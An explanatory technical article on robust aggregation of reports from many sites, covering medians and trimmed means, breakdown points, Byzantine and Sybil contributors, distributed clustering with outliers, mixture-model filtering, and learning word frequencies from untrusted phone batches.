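# Robust aggregation of reports from many sites when some contributors are corrupted

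## How reports from many sites are combined, and how corruption enters

Robust aggregation combines reports from many contributors into one result that stays near the truth even when some reports are false. A *site* is any contributor that holds its own data, such as a phone, a hospital, a machine in a data centre or a company. Each site sends a *summary*, a short report in place of the raw data, to a *coordinator*. The coordinator applies an *aggregation rule*, a fixed procedure that turns the summaries into one estimate, one model or one list of unusual points. The simplest rule is the average. Machine learning papers usually call a site a client or a worker and the coordinator a server, and they call the process federated learning when the result is a shared model. In federated learning, the summary is often a gradient, a vector that gives, for each model parameter, how fast the error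 on the site's data rises as that parameter increases. The coordinator moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the combined gradient to reduce the error, and the exchange repeats over many rounds.

Pooling the raw data would be simpler, and the classical methods of robust statistics assume it has been done, but it is often forbidden or impractical. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, describes groups of two to six hospitals whose data-governance rules forbid them to centralise patient records. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, report similar limits for banks and add that the largest models need more computation than one machine can supply. In the setting studied by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, a machine may send only one vector per round, with one entry for each model parameter, because sending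 all the data would take too much bandwidth. Competing companies also avoid sharing raw records because these would show rivals their customers and their failures. Since the raw data stay at the sites, the coordinator cannot check a report against the data behind it.

### Ten sites and one number

Suppose ten sites measure the same quantity. Seven honest sites report 4.8, 4.9, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.2, and three corrupted sites each report 50. The mean of the ten reports is 18.5, far above anything an honest site measured. The error has no upper limit. If the corrupted sites each report five million, the mean rises to about 1.5 million, and a single corrupted site could shift it just as far by reporting a large enough number.

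The *median* is the middle value after sorting or, for an even number of reports, the average of the two middle values. Here the fifth and sixth values are both 5.1, so the median is 5.1. To compute a *trimmed mean*, the coordinator drops a fixed number of reports from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. Dropping three from each end leaves 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.2, whose average is also 5.1. When the summaries are vectors, the coordinator can apply either rule to each coordinate.

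The honest sites' average is 5.0, so both rules are off by 0.1. Three corrupted sites can raise the median to 5.1 by reporting high values or lower it to 4.9 by reporting low ones, but they can't push it any further, whatever they report. Robustness in this sense limits the error without eliminating it.

If the three corrupted sites report 5.2 instead of 50, the median and the trimmed mean are both still 5.1. The plain mean is 5.06, which is closer to 5.0 than either of them. The attackers have moved the median as far upward as three sites can, and no outlier is visible.

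A standard outlier test, described in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017), confirms this. It divides each value's distance from the median by the MAD, a measure of spread equal to 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A score above about 2.5 marks an outlier. The corrupted sites each score about 151 when they report 50, but only 0.7 when they report 5.2, and in that case the highest score, 2.0, belongs to the honest site that reported 4.8. The older test, which counts standard deviations from the mean, misses even the reports of 50. Those three reports score only 1.4 each because they pull the mean towards them and inflate the standard deviation, an effect called masking.

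An aggregation rule can limit the damage without identifying the corrupted contributors. Hubert and Rousseeuw (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, treat robust estimation and outlier detection as separate goals, and warn that the most harmful outliers may pull a fitted model so far toward themselves that they no longer stand out. Yin and colleagues similarly note that moderately sized false messages from machines are hard to detect, and that even a few can reduce accuracy considerably.

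### How much corruption a rule can withstand

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest fraction of corrupted sites at which the error can be arbitrarily large. For the mean of ten reports, it is one in ten. The trimmed mean that drops three reports from each end fails at four in ten, because a fourth false report can remain after trimming. The median fails at five in ten, because one of the two middle values can then be false. With many sites, the median's breakdown point is about one half, which Rousseeuw and Hubert call the best possible value because the clean data have to be in the majority.

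To see why, suppose five sites report 5 and five report 50. The true value could be 5, with the second group corrupted, or 50, with the first group corrupted. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers in either case, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 22.5 in at least one of them. Replacing 50 with larger and larger numbers makes this error grow without limit.

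Only information from outside the reports can break the tie. A coordinator with its own trusted data can test each report against that data, though holding representative data may raise the same privacy problem that kept the records at the sites. Yin and colleagues also cite 2017 work by Charikar and others on data with a corrupted majority. Their method either returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is good, or uses a small set of verified points.

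Below one half, the coordinator still has to guess how many corrupted sites to allow for. Guess too low and the protection is gone: trimming two reports from each end of the ten-site list leaves one 50 in place and gives 12.55. Guessing too high has a cost as well. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measure a rule by its squared error, divided by the average squared distance of the honest reports from their own mean. In the ten-site example that ratio is about 0.58. They prove that if *n* sites report, *f* of them are corrupted and the rule allows for *g* corrupted sites (with *g* at least *f*), no rule can promise a ratio below

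*g* / (*n* − *f* − *g*).

For ten sites with three corrupted, an allowance of three gives 0.75 and an allowance of four gives 1.33. If all ten sites are honest, an allowance of three still gives 0.43. Protection reduces accuracy even when no site is corrupted, which fits the older finding that the median of clean, bell-shaped data is a less precise estimate than the mean. In the extreme case, the coordinator always answers zero. Yin and colleagues remark that such a coordinator is useless, even though no corrupted machine can affect it.

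### Bad data, false reports and false sites

Corruption can enter even at an honest site that follows the procedure, if some of its data points are wrong because a scanner is miscalibrated, a label is mistaken or a decimal point is misplaced. Suppose a site has a hundred readings, of which ninety-nine are 5 and one is 500 because of a typing error. It reports an average of 9.95. The site is the best place to correct this because it has the raw readings and could report their median, 5.

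A site may also send a false report, which may have nothing to do with its data even if the data are perfect. Researchers call such a site Byzantine, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing. In the model of Yin and colleagues, a Byzantine machine may send any message, have access to all the data and the algorithm, and collude with other Byzantine machines. Few real faults are that bad. González and colleagues list hardware and software failures and corrupted local data as causes alongside malice. But a guarantee against the worst behaviour also covers milder cases, so the coordinator need not identify why a report is wrong. Careful cleaning at the sites gives no protection, because a corrupted site can skip it. The coordinator must therefore provide the defence, which works by counting sites.

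Counting sites fails if one attacker can pose as many sites, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Against seven honest sites, an attacker with three accounts can move the median by 0.1. With seven accounts, the attacker supplies half of the fourteen reports, and by the argument above no aggregation rule can help. Safeguards outside the rule must verify each identity or make identities hard to create.

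### The same twenty bad points, placed differently

The effect of bad data points also depends on which sites hold them. For example, ten sites might hold a hundred points each, with twenty bad points among the thousand. If the data is assigned to sites at random, each site has two bad points on average, though some have a few more and some have none. If the placement is arbitrary, all twenty may be at one site, making a fifth of its data bad and leaving the other nine sites clean. Computer scientists call the random arrangement a *random partition*. An *adversarial partition* is one that may be the worst possible for the method in use, whether or not anyone intended it.

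Chen, Sadeqi Azer and Zhang (2018), in *A Practical Algorithm for Distributed Clustering and Outlier Detection*, explain when each assumption is natural. A dispatcher that sends incoming data to machines at random produces a random partition. Data collected independently at separate sites call for the adversarial assumption, since a broken sensor or a local event puts its outliers at one site. In their method, each site's summary must allow for some number of outliers, and that number depends on the assumption. With *t* outliers over *s* sites, an allowance of 2*t*/*s* per site is enough under a random partition, which is four in the picture above. Under an adversarial partition, any site might hold all *t* outliers, so every site must allow for all twenty, and the total allowance rises from 40 to 200.

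The smaller allowance holds only with high probability, and only when there are many outliers per site. The proof assumes that *t*/*s* grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of data points. Twenty outliers over ten sites are too few, since more than a third of random assignments would put five or more at some site.

Whether corruption does more harm when it is concentrated at one site or spread across many depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose ten sites hold 100 points each, every good point is 5 and every bad point is 105. Each site reports its average, and the coordinator takes the median of the reports. If all twenty bad points are at one site, that site reports 25, the other nine report 5, and the median is 5. If each site has two bad points, all ten report 7 and the median is 7. The even spread is worse under this rule, and it is also harder to detect because no site's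 report differs from the others.

### Discarding an outlier and labelling it

An outlier is a data point or report far from the rest. It may be false or mistaken, or it may be true but rare. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) distinguishes two purposes in handling outliers. In estimation, outliers are a nuisance and the aim is a result that resists them. In intrusion detection, the analyst is looking for the outliers and models normal behaviour only to find them. A trimmed mean suits estimation but not detection. On the ten-site list, it drops the three reports of 50 along with the honest 4.8, 4.9 and 4.9. Losing those honest reports hardly affects the estimate, but a list of suspects made from the six dropped reports would be wrong about half of them.

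Labelling keeps the outlier and marks it for inspection. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend this over deletion, because an outlier can come from unusual circumstances or from a different population. Statisticians illustrate the danger of deletion with the story that NASA missed the Antarctic ozone hole because its software threw out the low readings. For *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) asked NASA and received a different account from Richard McPeters, who headed its ozone processing team. The software flagged readings under 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) as possible errors, since nobody had reliably measured values so low before 1983. In July 1984 the team noticed a sudden increase in flags for October 1983. It compared the satellite data with readings from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data it then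 had. The station had reported a normal-looking 300, but this was wrong because its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

In that case the outlier was true and the unremarkable report was the mistake, made by an honest site. Checking against a second source can mislead when that source is wrong. Flagging and discarding were also less distinct than the 1990 letter suggests. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that the software could not reliably process values far outside the range of 200 to 650 units, and that flagging them at first caused a "large rejection" of Antarctic data. If later steps leave out flagged values, flagging has much the same effect as deletion. It made a difference here because people were watching the number of flags. Even so, the check against the mistaken report delayed NASA's announcement by a few months, and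 a British team published first, in May 1985.

### What a guarantee assumes

Guarantees for robust aggregation depend on different combinations of three assumptions: few sites are corrupted, honest reports resemble each other, and the attacker does not choose which sites are corrupted.

Whether the corrupted sites are "few" depends on what the rule counts. Many systems weight each site by the amount of data it holds, which is sensible when all sites are honest. In one of the collections of medical images that Malkani tested, one of the six centres holds 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median then returns that centre's report, so corrupting that centre alone is enough to break the rule. When it attacked, the rules that depend on weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points of accuracy to the attack itself, compared with 2.3 to 3.8 points for rules that count every centre once. *Temporal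 Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that a median also depends on the corrupted share among the sites that report in a given round, and not only on the share overall. If five of the ten sites in the example are chosen at random to report each round, all three corrupted sites are among them in one round out of twelve on average, and in that round they are the majority.

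The remaining error depends on how closely the honest reports agree. If their spread were ten times as large, with values of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the same three reports of 50 would move the median to 6 instead of 5.1. Real differences between honest sites, known as heterogeneity, therefore let an attacker shift the result further. They also lead robust rules to drop unusual but honest sites.

A plain median of ten reports has the same guarantee whichever three sites are corrupted, but their placement matters once the coordinator puts sites into groups. Some systems average the reports in pairs before taking the median, to make honest reports more alike. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that this lowers the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case, when every corrupted report lands in a different pair.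 Ten sites make five pairs. If two of the three corrupted sites share a pair, only two pair averages are false and the median stays accurate. If each corrupted site has an honest partner, three of the five averages are false and the median jumps to about 27.5. Random pairing separates the three corrupted sites two times in three, and an attacker who can choose the pairs can always separate them.

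## Clustering network traffic held at twenty sites

Suppose a company has twenty offices, each with a log of its network connections. Most connections follow a few common patterns, and a small number fit none of them. The security team wants a short description of the patterns and a list of the connections that don't fit. Clustering, which groups similar data points, can supply both. Chen and colleagues designed their 2018 method to do this with a single short report from each site, and they tried it on records of 4.9 million network connections.

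### Centres and discarded points

Each record becomes a point with one coordinate for each numerical feature, such as the length of the connection. The *(k,t)-median* problem is to choose at most *k* centres and discard at most *t* points, called outliers, so that the remaining points have the smallest possible total distance to their nearest centres. The *(k,t)-means* problem uses squared distances instead, which gives distant points more influence. Both *k* and *t* are fixed beforehand, and Chen and colleagues treat choosing them as a separate problem.

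Suppose a method clusters the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and 100 around two centres. If it can discard one point, it drops 100 and puts the centres at 2 and 12, for a total distance of 4. If it can't discard any, the best it can do is give 100 its own centre and group the other six numbers around the second, which merges the two real groups and raises the total distance to 30.

Finding the best solution takes too long on large data sets, so practical methods aim for an objective value within a constant factor of the best.

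### What each site sends

Each site starts from its outlier allowance, here called its *outlier budget*, and builds the summary in rounds:

1. The site draws a random sample from the points it still has. The sample size is a small multiple of *k*, or of the logarithm of the number of data points if that is larger.
2. It grows a ball around every sampled point, with the same radius for all, until the balls together cover a fixed fraction of the remaining points. This fraction, *β*, is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5.
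3. It assigns each covered point to the nearest sampled point and removes the covered points.
4. It starts again with what is left, and stops once the number of remaining points is at most eight times the outlier budget.

The site sends each sampled point, weighted by the number of points assigned to that point. It also sends each leftover point with a weight of 1.

Randomly sampled points usually fall in crowded regions, where small balls cover many points. Isolated points tend to stay outside the balls until the end, so the leftover points include most of the outliers, along with many ordinary points. The site doesn't try to tell the two apart, and it couldn't do so reliably, because a kind of connection that is rare at one office may be common at the other nineteen.

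The coordinator pools the twenty summaries and clusters the weighted points again, with *k* centres and *t* outliers for the whole company. The points it discards are the global outliers. The sites use sampled records as representatives, rather than averages of several records, so that each outlier can be traced to a particular connection.

### The guarantee under random partition

The main theorem shows that, with high probability, the total distance between the points and their representatives in the summary is at most a constant multiple of the best possible clustering cost. If the coordinator's clustering method is within a factor of *γ* of the best, the final result is within a factor of a constant times *γ* of the best.

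The proof depends on having enough clean points in each round. As long as more than eight times the budget remains, the balls cover at least a quarter of the remaining points, which is more than twice the budget. If the site has no more outliers than its budget, at least half of the covered points are clean, so covering the outliers adds no more than the cost the proof already allows for the clean points covered with them. At least half of the remaining points are also clean. From this, Chen and colleagues show that even *k* perfectly placed centres would need balls at least half as large to cover a somewhat bigger share of the clean points. In any solution, a fixed share of the clean points is therefore at least half a ball radius from the nearest centre, so the best solution has a comparable cost.

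All of this requires that no site has more outliers than its budget. A random partition of 5,000 outliers across twenty sites puts 250 at each site on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. The budget of 2*t*/*s*, here 500, is sixteen standard deviations above that average.

The budgets then add up to 2*t* regardless of the number of sites, and the total communication is O(*sk* log *n* + *t*) points, where *n* is the number of data points and O(...) leaves out constant factors. Under an adversarial partition, every site gets the full budget *t*, and the total becomes O(*s*(*k* log *n* + *t*)).

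The theorem bounds the clustering cost. It gives no bound on how many of the true outliers end up on the coordinator's list.

### All the outliers at one office

Suppose the company has a million records, 50,000 at each office, and 5,000 of them are outliers, all at the one office where an intruder is active. The random-partition budget is 500, and the office stops once at most 4,000 points remain, so at least 1,000 outliers end up inside balls. Unless the office sampled such an outlier, the record only adds one to the weight of some other point, and the coordinator can't label it.

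The proof fails before that. Take *β* = 0.45 and suppose, in the method's favour, that the balls cover all the clean points before any outliers. After three rounds, 8,318 points remain and 5,000 of them are outliers, so fewer than half are clean. The fourth round covers the last 3,318 clean points and 426 outliers. The remaining 4,574 points are all outliers, but there are still more than 4,000 of them, so the office runs a fifth round, which covers another 2,059. By the end, about half of the outliers are inside balls.

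A budget of 5,000 at every office would prevent this because it raises the stopping point to 40,000. But an office with 50,000 records then runs only one round, the balls cover less than half of its records, and it sends the rest. With *β* = 0.45, each office sends 27,500 records and the company sends 550,000 in total, more than half of the raw data.

These figures use the constants in the published pseudocode, but the program that Chen and colleagues tested must have used different ones. On a simulated data set with the same dimensions and *k* = 100, the pseudocode would produce about 70,000 summary points in total. The tables list 24,000, or 1,200 per site. (The paper also gives *β* as 4.5 in the experiments, presumably a slip for 0.45.) Smaller summaries make a concentration of outliers at one site more harmful, because a site that sends about 1,200 points can't pass on 5,000 outliers.

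### Tests on simulated data and recorded traffic

For the simulated data sets, Chen and colleagues placed 100 centres at random in five dimensions and scattered 10,000 points around each. They moved 5,000 of the million points by a random amount to make outliers. The number in each data set's name is the spread around each centre, so the outliers are harder to find in gauss-0.4 than in gauss-0.1. The traffic data come from the 1999 KDD Cup competition and have 34 numerical features and 45,747 outliers.

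The main comparison was with k-means++, which picks points one at a time and favours those far from the ones already picked. Each site used it to build a summary of about the same size, and the coordinator's step was the same for both methods.

| Data set | Summary method | Outliers that reached the coordinator | Outliers labelled (recall) | Labels that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
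| gauss-0.1 | ball-growing | 98.9% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| gauss-0.1 | k-means++ | 57.4% | 57.4% | 97.5% |
| gauss-0.4 | ball-growing | 82.0% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| gauss-0.4 | k-means++ | 21.6% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| KDD Cup, full | ball-growing | 77.5% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| KDD Cup, full | k-means++ | 21.9% | 14.4% | 28.3% |

Ball-growing was also about seven times as fast as k-means++. K-means||, a variant that needs many rounds of communication, did slightly better than k-means++ on the simulated data but had not finished running on the full traffic data after eight hours. When the summaries were purely random samples, the coordinator found about 2% of the outliers.

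The total distances hardly differ between methods. On gauss-0.1, the total was 208,000 for ball-growing, 210,000 for k-means++ and 217,000 for random sampling. Random sampling missed nearly all the outliers even though its total was only 4% higher than ball-growing's, so a guarantee about total distance is weak evidence that a method will find outliers.

On the traffic data, the sites lost 22% of the outliers, the coordinator missed about another 20%, and four in ten of the coordinator's labels were wrong. About 98% of the records belong to three classes: normal traffic and two attacks, neptune and smurf, which flood a target with connections to overwhelm it. Smurf alone makes up 56.8% of the data. Chen and colleagues counted only the small classes as outliers, so they treated the two biggest attacks as clusters. The method therefore finds rare connections, whether or not they are hostile.

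The theorem also doesn't quite cover the system they tested. For the second clustering, the coordinator used k-means--, which alternates between discarding the farthest points and recomputing the centres. This method works well in practice but has no worst-case guarantee. They also divided the data among the sites at random in every test, so they did not test the case of twenty separate offices with an intruder at one of them.

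### Finding out where the outliers are first

A coordinator that knew how many outliers each site held could tell each site how many points to discard. *Distributed Partial Clustering* (Guha, Li and Zhang, 2017) had already shown how to find this out with one extra exchange. Each site calculates its local clustering objective after discarding 0, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to *t* points, and sends the resulting curve to the coordinator. From the curves, the coordinator computes how much each further discarded point would reduce the objective at each site. It ranks the reductions from all sites together and accepts the largest 2*t*. It then announces the cut-off, and each site sends its centres, their weights and the number of outliers that the cut-off allows.

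Ranking works only if the savings at each site shrink from one discarded point to the next. Otherwise the coordinator could stop at a small saving and miss a larger one after it. The savings on real cost curves don't always shrink, so each site first replaces its curve with the lower convex hull, which is the highest curve that stays on or below the original and has shrinking savings. Guha and colleagues show that this has only a mild effect on the final cost.

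If all 5,000 outliers are at one office, that office's curve falls steeply until it has discarded them, while the other curves are nearly flat, so most of the budget goes to that office. Rounding can raise the total budget from 2*t* to 3*t*, and each office also sends 2*k* centres. With *k* = 100, the coordinator receives at most 19,000 points wherever the outliers are, compared with about 550,000 when every office must allow for the worst case.

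The drawback is that the work at each site grows with the square of the number of records. For 50,000 records that means billions of steps, so Chen and colleagues rejected the method as impractical. The final clustering may also discard slightly more than *t* points to keep the coordinator's work manageable.

### Summaries since 2018

The two-round method sends on the order of *sk* + *t* points. In *Robust Communication-Optimal Distributed Clustering Algorithms* (2019), Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better when the partition is arbitrary, even if the clusters are equally large and very far apart. They also describe a 2018 method by Li and Guo whose communication doesn't depend on *t*. That method may discard (1 + *ε*)*t* points instead of *t*, for a small *ε* that the user chooses.

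Li and Guo's method can take exponential computing time at the sites. Grunau and Rozhoň (2020) avoided this in *Adapting k-means algorithms for outliers*. In the simpler version of their method, all sites use the same distance threshold, and each site counts every record beyond it as an outlier. The site sends its weighted centres and the number of outliers, but not the outliers themselves, so it sends little data and keeps the unusual records private. But the security team would learn only that one office has 5,000 odd connections, and would have to ask that office which ones they are.

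*Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends budget division to clustering that minimises the largest distance to a centre instead of the total. This reduces the communication due to outliers from 2*st* points to 4*t*. With ten sites and 5% outliers, 2*st* is as large as the whole data set, so sending that many points would save no communication. The paper's bounds require the clean points to have a simple geometric structure, but the outliers can be anywhere, including where an attacker would put them.

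More theoretical research studies how small a *coreset* can be. A coreset is a summary of the data that gives the cost of every possible choice of centres to within a factor of 1 ± *ε*. *Coresets for Robust Clustering via Black-box Reductions to Vanilla Case* (Jiang and Lou, 2025) lists the sizes proved for data with *t* outliers. In 2012 the best bound for the median problem contained the factor (*k* + *t*)^(*k* + *t*), which is enormous for any realistic input. By 2023 the best bound was about *t* + *k*³/*ε*⁵, and a later result reduced it to *t* + *k*²/*ε*⁴. Jiang and Lou's own bound grows almost linearly with *k*.

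Outliers cause little trouble in dense regions. If every point has many close neighbours, discarding any *t* points barely changes the clustering cost, and an ordinary coreset already works. The construction therefore separates the dense part of the data from a sparse remainder. In the simplest version, the summary keeps every point of the remainder.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, robustness adds the smaller of *kt*/*ε* and *t*/*ε*² points to an ordinary coreset. For the company's 100 centres and 5,000 outliers, with an error of 10%, these are five million and 500,000. The company has only a million records, so the bound guarantees little reduction in size, although actual coresets may be much smaller. If the outliers may all be at one office, each of the twenty offices also needs a coreset that allows for all 5,000.

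In general, the number of points in a coreset must be at least proportional to the number of outliers, *t*. *Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering* (2025) aims for a total of about *t* plus the size of the best ordinary coreset. This is difficult because a tiny shift of the centres can completely change which points count as outliers. For a single centre, *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median* (2025) removes the dependence on *t*.

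### When an office lies

All of these methods allow for strange outliers, but they assume that each site really has the records it sends and that its weights are true counts. Intruders who control an office's logging server can break both assumptions without knowing much about the method.

In the simplest attack, the corrupted office fills the outlier list by reporting 5,000 invented records scattered far from everything else. The coordinator discards the 5,000 points that would add most to the clustering error. These are now the invented ones, so the real outliers at the other offices go unlabelled.

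Forged weights can ruin the clusters as well. Suppose the office reports 110 invented points, each with a weight of 450 and extremely far from the others and from the real traffic. Their total weight is 49,500, which looks normal for an office with 50,000 records. The coordinator can discard a total weight of 5,000, enough to remove eleven of these points. Leaving any of the other 99 without its own centre would increase the clustering error by more than placing an extra centre among the real data could reduce it. The invented points therefore take 99 of the 100 centres, leaving one for the other nineteen offices to share.

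The two-round method is also vulnerable because the sites supply the cost curves that determine the budgets. A site that reports a huge cost reduction for every discarded point can take up to *t* of the 2*t* places in the ranking. Two such sites can take all of them, leaving the honest sites no budget for their outliers.

No aggregation rule can fully solve this when the outliers may all be at one site. An honest office under attack and a lying office that invents an attack can send the same report, so the coordinator has to treat them alike. An office can also hide an intrusion by leaving the records out, because no other office has a copy. A second record of the same connection, for instance from the network at its other end, would help in both cases. *Reliable Distributed Clustering with Redundant Data Assignment* (2020) assigns overlapping data to machines for reliability, but leaves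 protection against Byzantine machines to future work.

A coordinator can protect the description of the common patterns if most offices see the same ones. It then compares whole reports with each other. Ordinary clustering methods are not suited to this. Lloyd's method, the standard algorithm for k-means, repeatedly averages the points in each group. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) points out that this can give an arbitrarily bad result if Byzantine machines send distant points.

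*Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models* (Zhang, Tan and Chen, 2024) replaces clusters with a *mixture model*, which describes the data as a blend of several distributions, such as bell curves. Each distribution, or component, has a weight, which is the share of the data that belongs to it. Every site fits a mixture to its own data and sends the coordinator its components' weights and parameters. The coordinator can't simply take medians of these numbers, because the order of the components is arbitrary and one site's first component may be another site's third.

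The coordinator therefore compares the mixtures as whole curves, which do not depend on the order of the components. It measures the distance between every pair of reports, then finds the smallest radius around each report that contains at least half of all reports. The report with the smallest radius becomes the reference. The coordinator keeps the reports within *ρ* times that radius of the reference, where *ρ* is a tolerance slightly above 1, and merges them into one mixture. Because false weights change the curve as false centres do, the filter covers both. Comparing mixtures of five components in ten dimensions from 100 machines took about 25 seconds on a laptop.

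The guarantee holds if fewer than half of the sites are corrupted. For *n* data points on *s* sites, with a corrupted fraction *α*, the error is of the order

1/√*n* + *αρ*/√(*n*/*s*).

The first term is the error that would remain if all sites were honest, and the second is the error added by the corrupted ones. For a million records and five corrupted sites out of twenty, with *ρ* at about 1.35, the terms are 0.0010 and 0.0015, again without constants. These figures only illustrate the proportions, because the theory assumes that the number of sites keeps growing, and twenty is small. The filter removes reports far from the truth, so the second term comes from false reports close enough to the truth to pass, much like the reports of 5.2 in the ten-site example.

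This filter keeps or drops whole reports, which wastes information when only part of a report is wrong. Suppose the mixtures have three components, and six of the twenty sites send a false first component, six others a false second and another six a false third. Eighteen reports are then partly wrong, so there is no honest majority, but each component is still right in fourteen of the twenty reports. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by filtering each component separately. The coordinator tries every report as a template, matches the components of all other reports to it and keeps the template that gives the tightest groups. It then drops the components that are far from the rest of their group.

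Each component needs an honest majority, and at least one site must send an entirely correct report, though the coordinator needn't know which site it is. Under further conditions, such as false components lying far enough from the true ones, the error shrinks as fast as if the coordinator had known from the start which components to trust. The theorem covers plain maximum-likelihood fits, but not the more stable modified fit used in the experiments on bell-curve mixtures.

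The problem is different when sites hold different features of the same records, as when one department logs connection times and another logs data volumes. *VertCoHiRF* (2026) describes a clustering method for this arrangement and a test in which one of three participants lies. That participant lies only when ranking candidate centres, and the test assumes that all three have already agreed on an honest list of candidates.

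Both mixture methods assume that the data were randomly divided among the sites, so that honest reports differ only by chance. The same assumption justified the budget of 500, and the office with the intruder violates it again. If the 5,000 unusual connections change that office's mixture enough, the coordinator will remove its report, or the affected components, as corrupted. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Tian and others that lets honest sites have different mixtures and tolerates corruption at fewer than a third of the sites. However, its combined estimate converges no faster than one a single site could make from its own data.

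## Learning word frequencies from phones, some of them hostile

A phone has far less data than the offices in the last example, which each had enough records to describe their own traffic. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider a keyboard developer who wants to learn which word people mean when they make a certain typing error, or which word usually follows a certain phrase. No single person types enough to answer the question, so the developer has to combine data from many phones. Some phone owners may want the keyboard to make embarrassing suggestions. Qiao and Valiant recall that in 2006 a coordinated campaign of links made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

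In this model, each phone sends a *batch* of *k* samples, here *k* words typed in the situation of interest. The order of the words carries no information, so a list of counts is enough. A fraction *ε* of the phones is corrupted, and these phones choose their batches after seeing all the honest ones. People's habits differ, so each honest phone draws its words from its own distribution, which lies within a distance *η* of the target distribution the coordinator wants to learn.

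Papers on this problem measure error in two ways. The *L1 distance* adds up the absolute errors in the frequencies of all words. The *total variation distance* is half the L1 distance, and it equals the largest error in the combined frequency of any set of words. If there are only two words and the estimate for one is off by 0.001, the estimate for the other is off by the same amount, so the L1 distance is 0.002 and the total variation distance is 0.001. The limit *η* is a total variation distance.

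### Why it helps to know which samples came together

Suppose a word makes up half of the target distribution and every honest phone draws its words from exactly that distribution. With 200 samples per phone, the word's observed frequency on an honest phone varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.035. For a word with frequency *f* and *k* samples per phone, the standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*k*), which is at most 1/(2√*k*).

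Suppose 4% of the phones are corrupted and send only this word. If the coordinator pools all samples without tracking which phone sent each one, the estimated frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.52. For a rare word, the same attack adds almost 0.04. The error of the pooled estimate is therefore about *ε*, however many samples there are.

If the coordinator keeps the batches separate, it can drop the phones that report a frequency of 1, which is 14 standard deviations above the centre. To avoid being dropped, the corrupted phones have to report something an honest phone might plausibly send, such as 0.57, which is two standard deviations above the centre. The average then rises by only 0.04 × 0.07, or 0.0028. In general, attackers who control a fraction *ε* of the batches can move each by a few multiples of 1/√*k*, so they shift the result by about *ε*/√*k*.

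The median has a similar limit. If hostile phones send the highest 4% of the reports, the middle report comes from just above the 52nd percentile of the honest phones. On a smooth bell curve with this spread, that is 0.0018 above the centre. But the median doesn't work for rare words, because a word with a frequency of 0.001 is missing from about 82% of honest batches, so its median reported frequency is zero.

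All of this requires the coordinator to see each phone's counts separately. If it saw only their sum, it would have only the pooled sample.

### A floor that more phones cannot lower

Qiao and Valiant proved that, with enough phones, an algorithm can reach an L1 error of O(*η* + *ε*/√*k*). They also proved that no algorithm can, with probability above one half, get the error below

2*η* + *ε*/√(2*k*).

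For *ε* = 0.04, *k* = 200 and *η* = 0, this floor is 0.04/√400, or 0.002. In a two-word vocabulary, that means an error of 0.001 in each frequency.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the coordinator. The true frequency of the word is 0.499 in one and 0.501 in the other. A batch of 200 words is weak evidence of which is true, because the probabilities of the possible batches differ by only about 2% in total. The corrupted phones can hide this difference. For each possible batch, the proof takes the larger of its two probabilities, then scales the resulting list down so that it adds up to 1. The honest phones' 96% share fits within the scaled list in either situation, and the corrupted phones send the rest. The coordinator then receives the same mixture of batches in both situations, so it gives the same answer, which is off by at least 0.001 in one of them.

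Adding phones only lets the coordinator measure this mixture more precisely. With 10,000 phones, chance variation in the average frequency is about 0.00035, and with a million it is 0.000035, but the floor stays at 0.001. Collecting four times as many samples from each phone halves the floor, because larger batches make the two situations easier to tell apart.

Differences between honest phones raise the floor by the same amount whatever the batch size. If *η* is 0.01, they add 0.02, ten times as much as the attackers do in this example. Differences between honest sites cause a similar but more complicated problem when the sites train a model.

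### From every subset to a few suspicious ones

With a large vocabulary, checking one word at a time isn't enough. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common words, and the corrupted phones send only words from the first 500. In the pooled data, the frequency of each of those words rises by 0.00004, which is too small to notice, but their combined frequency rises by 0.02. On a corrupted phone, these 500 words make up the whole batch instead of half of it, but the coordinator can detect this only by checking the right set of words.

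Comparing whole reports, as the filter for mixture models does, also fails here. Jain and Orlitsky (2019) point out in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* that a short batch from a large vocabulary is always far from the true distribution. If an honest phone sends 200 samples from 10,000 equally common words, its batch misses at least 98% of the words, so its L1 distance from the true distribution is at least 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

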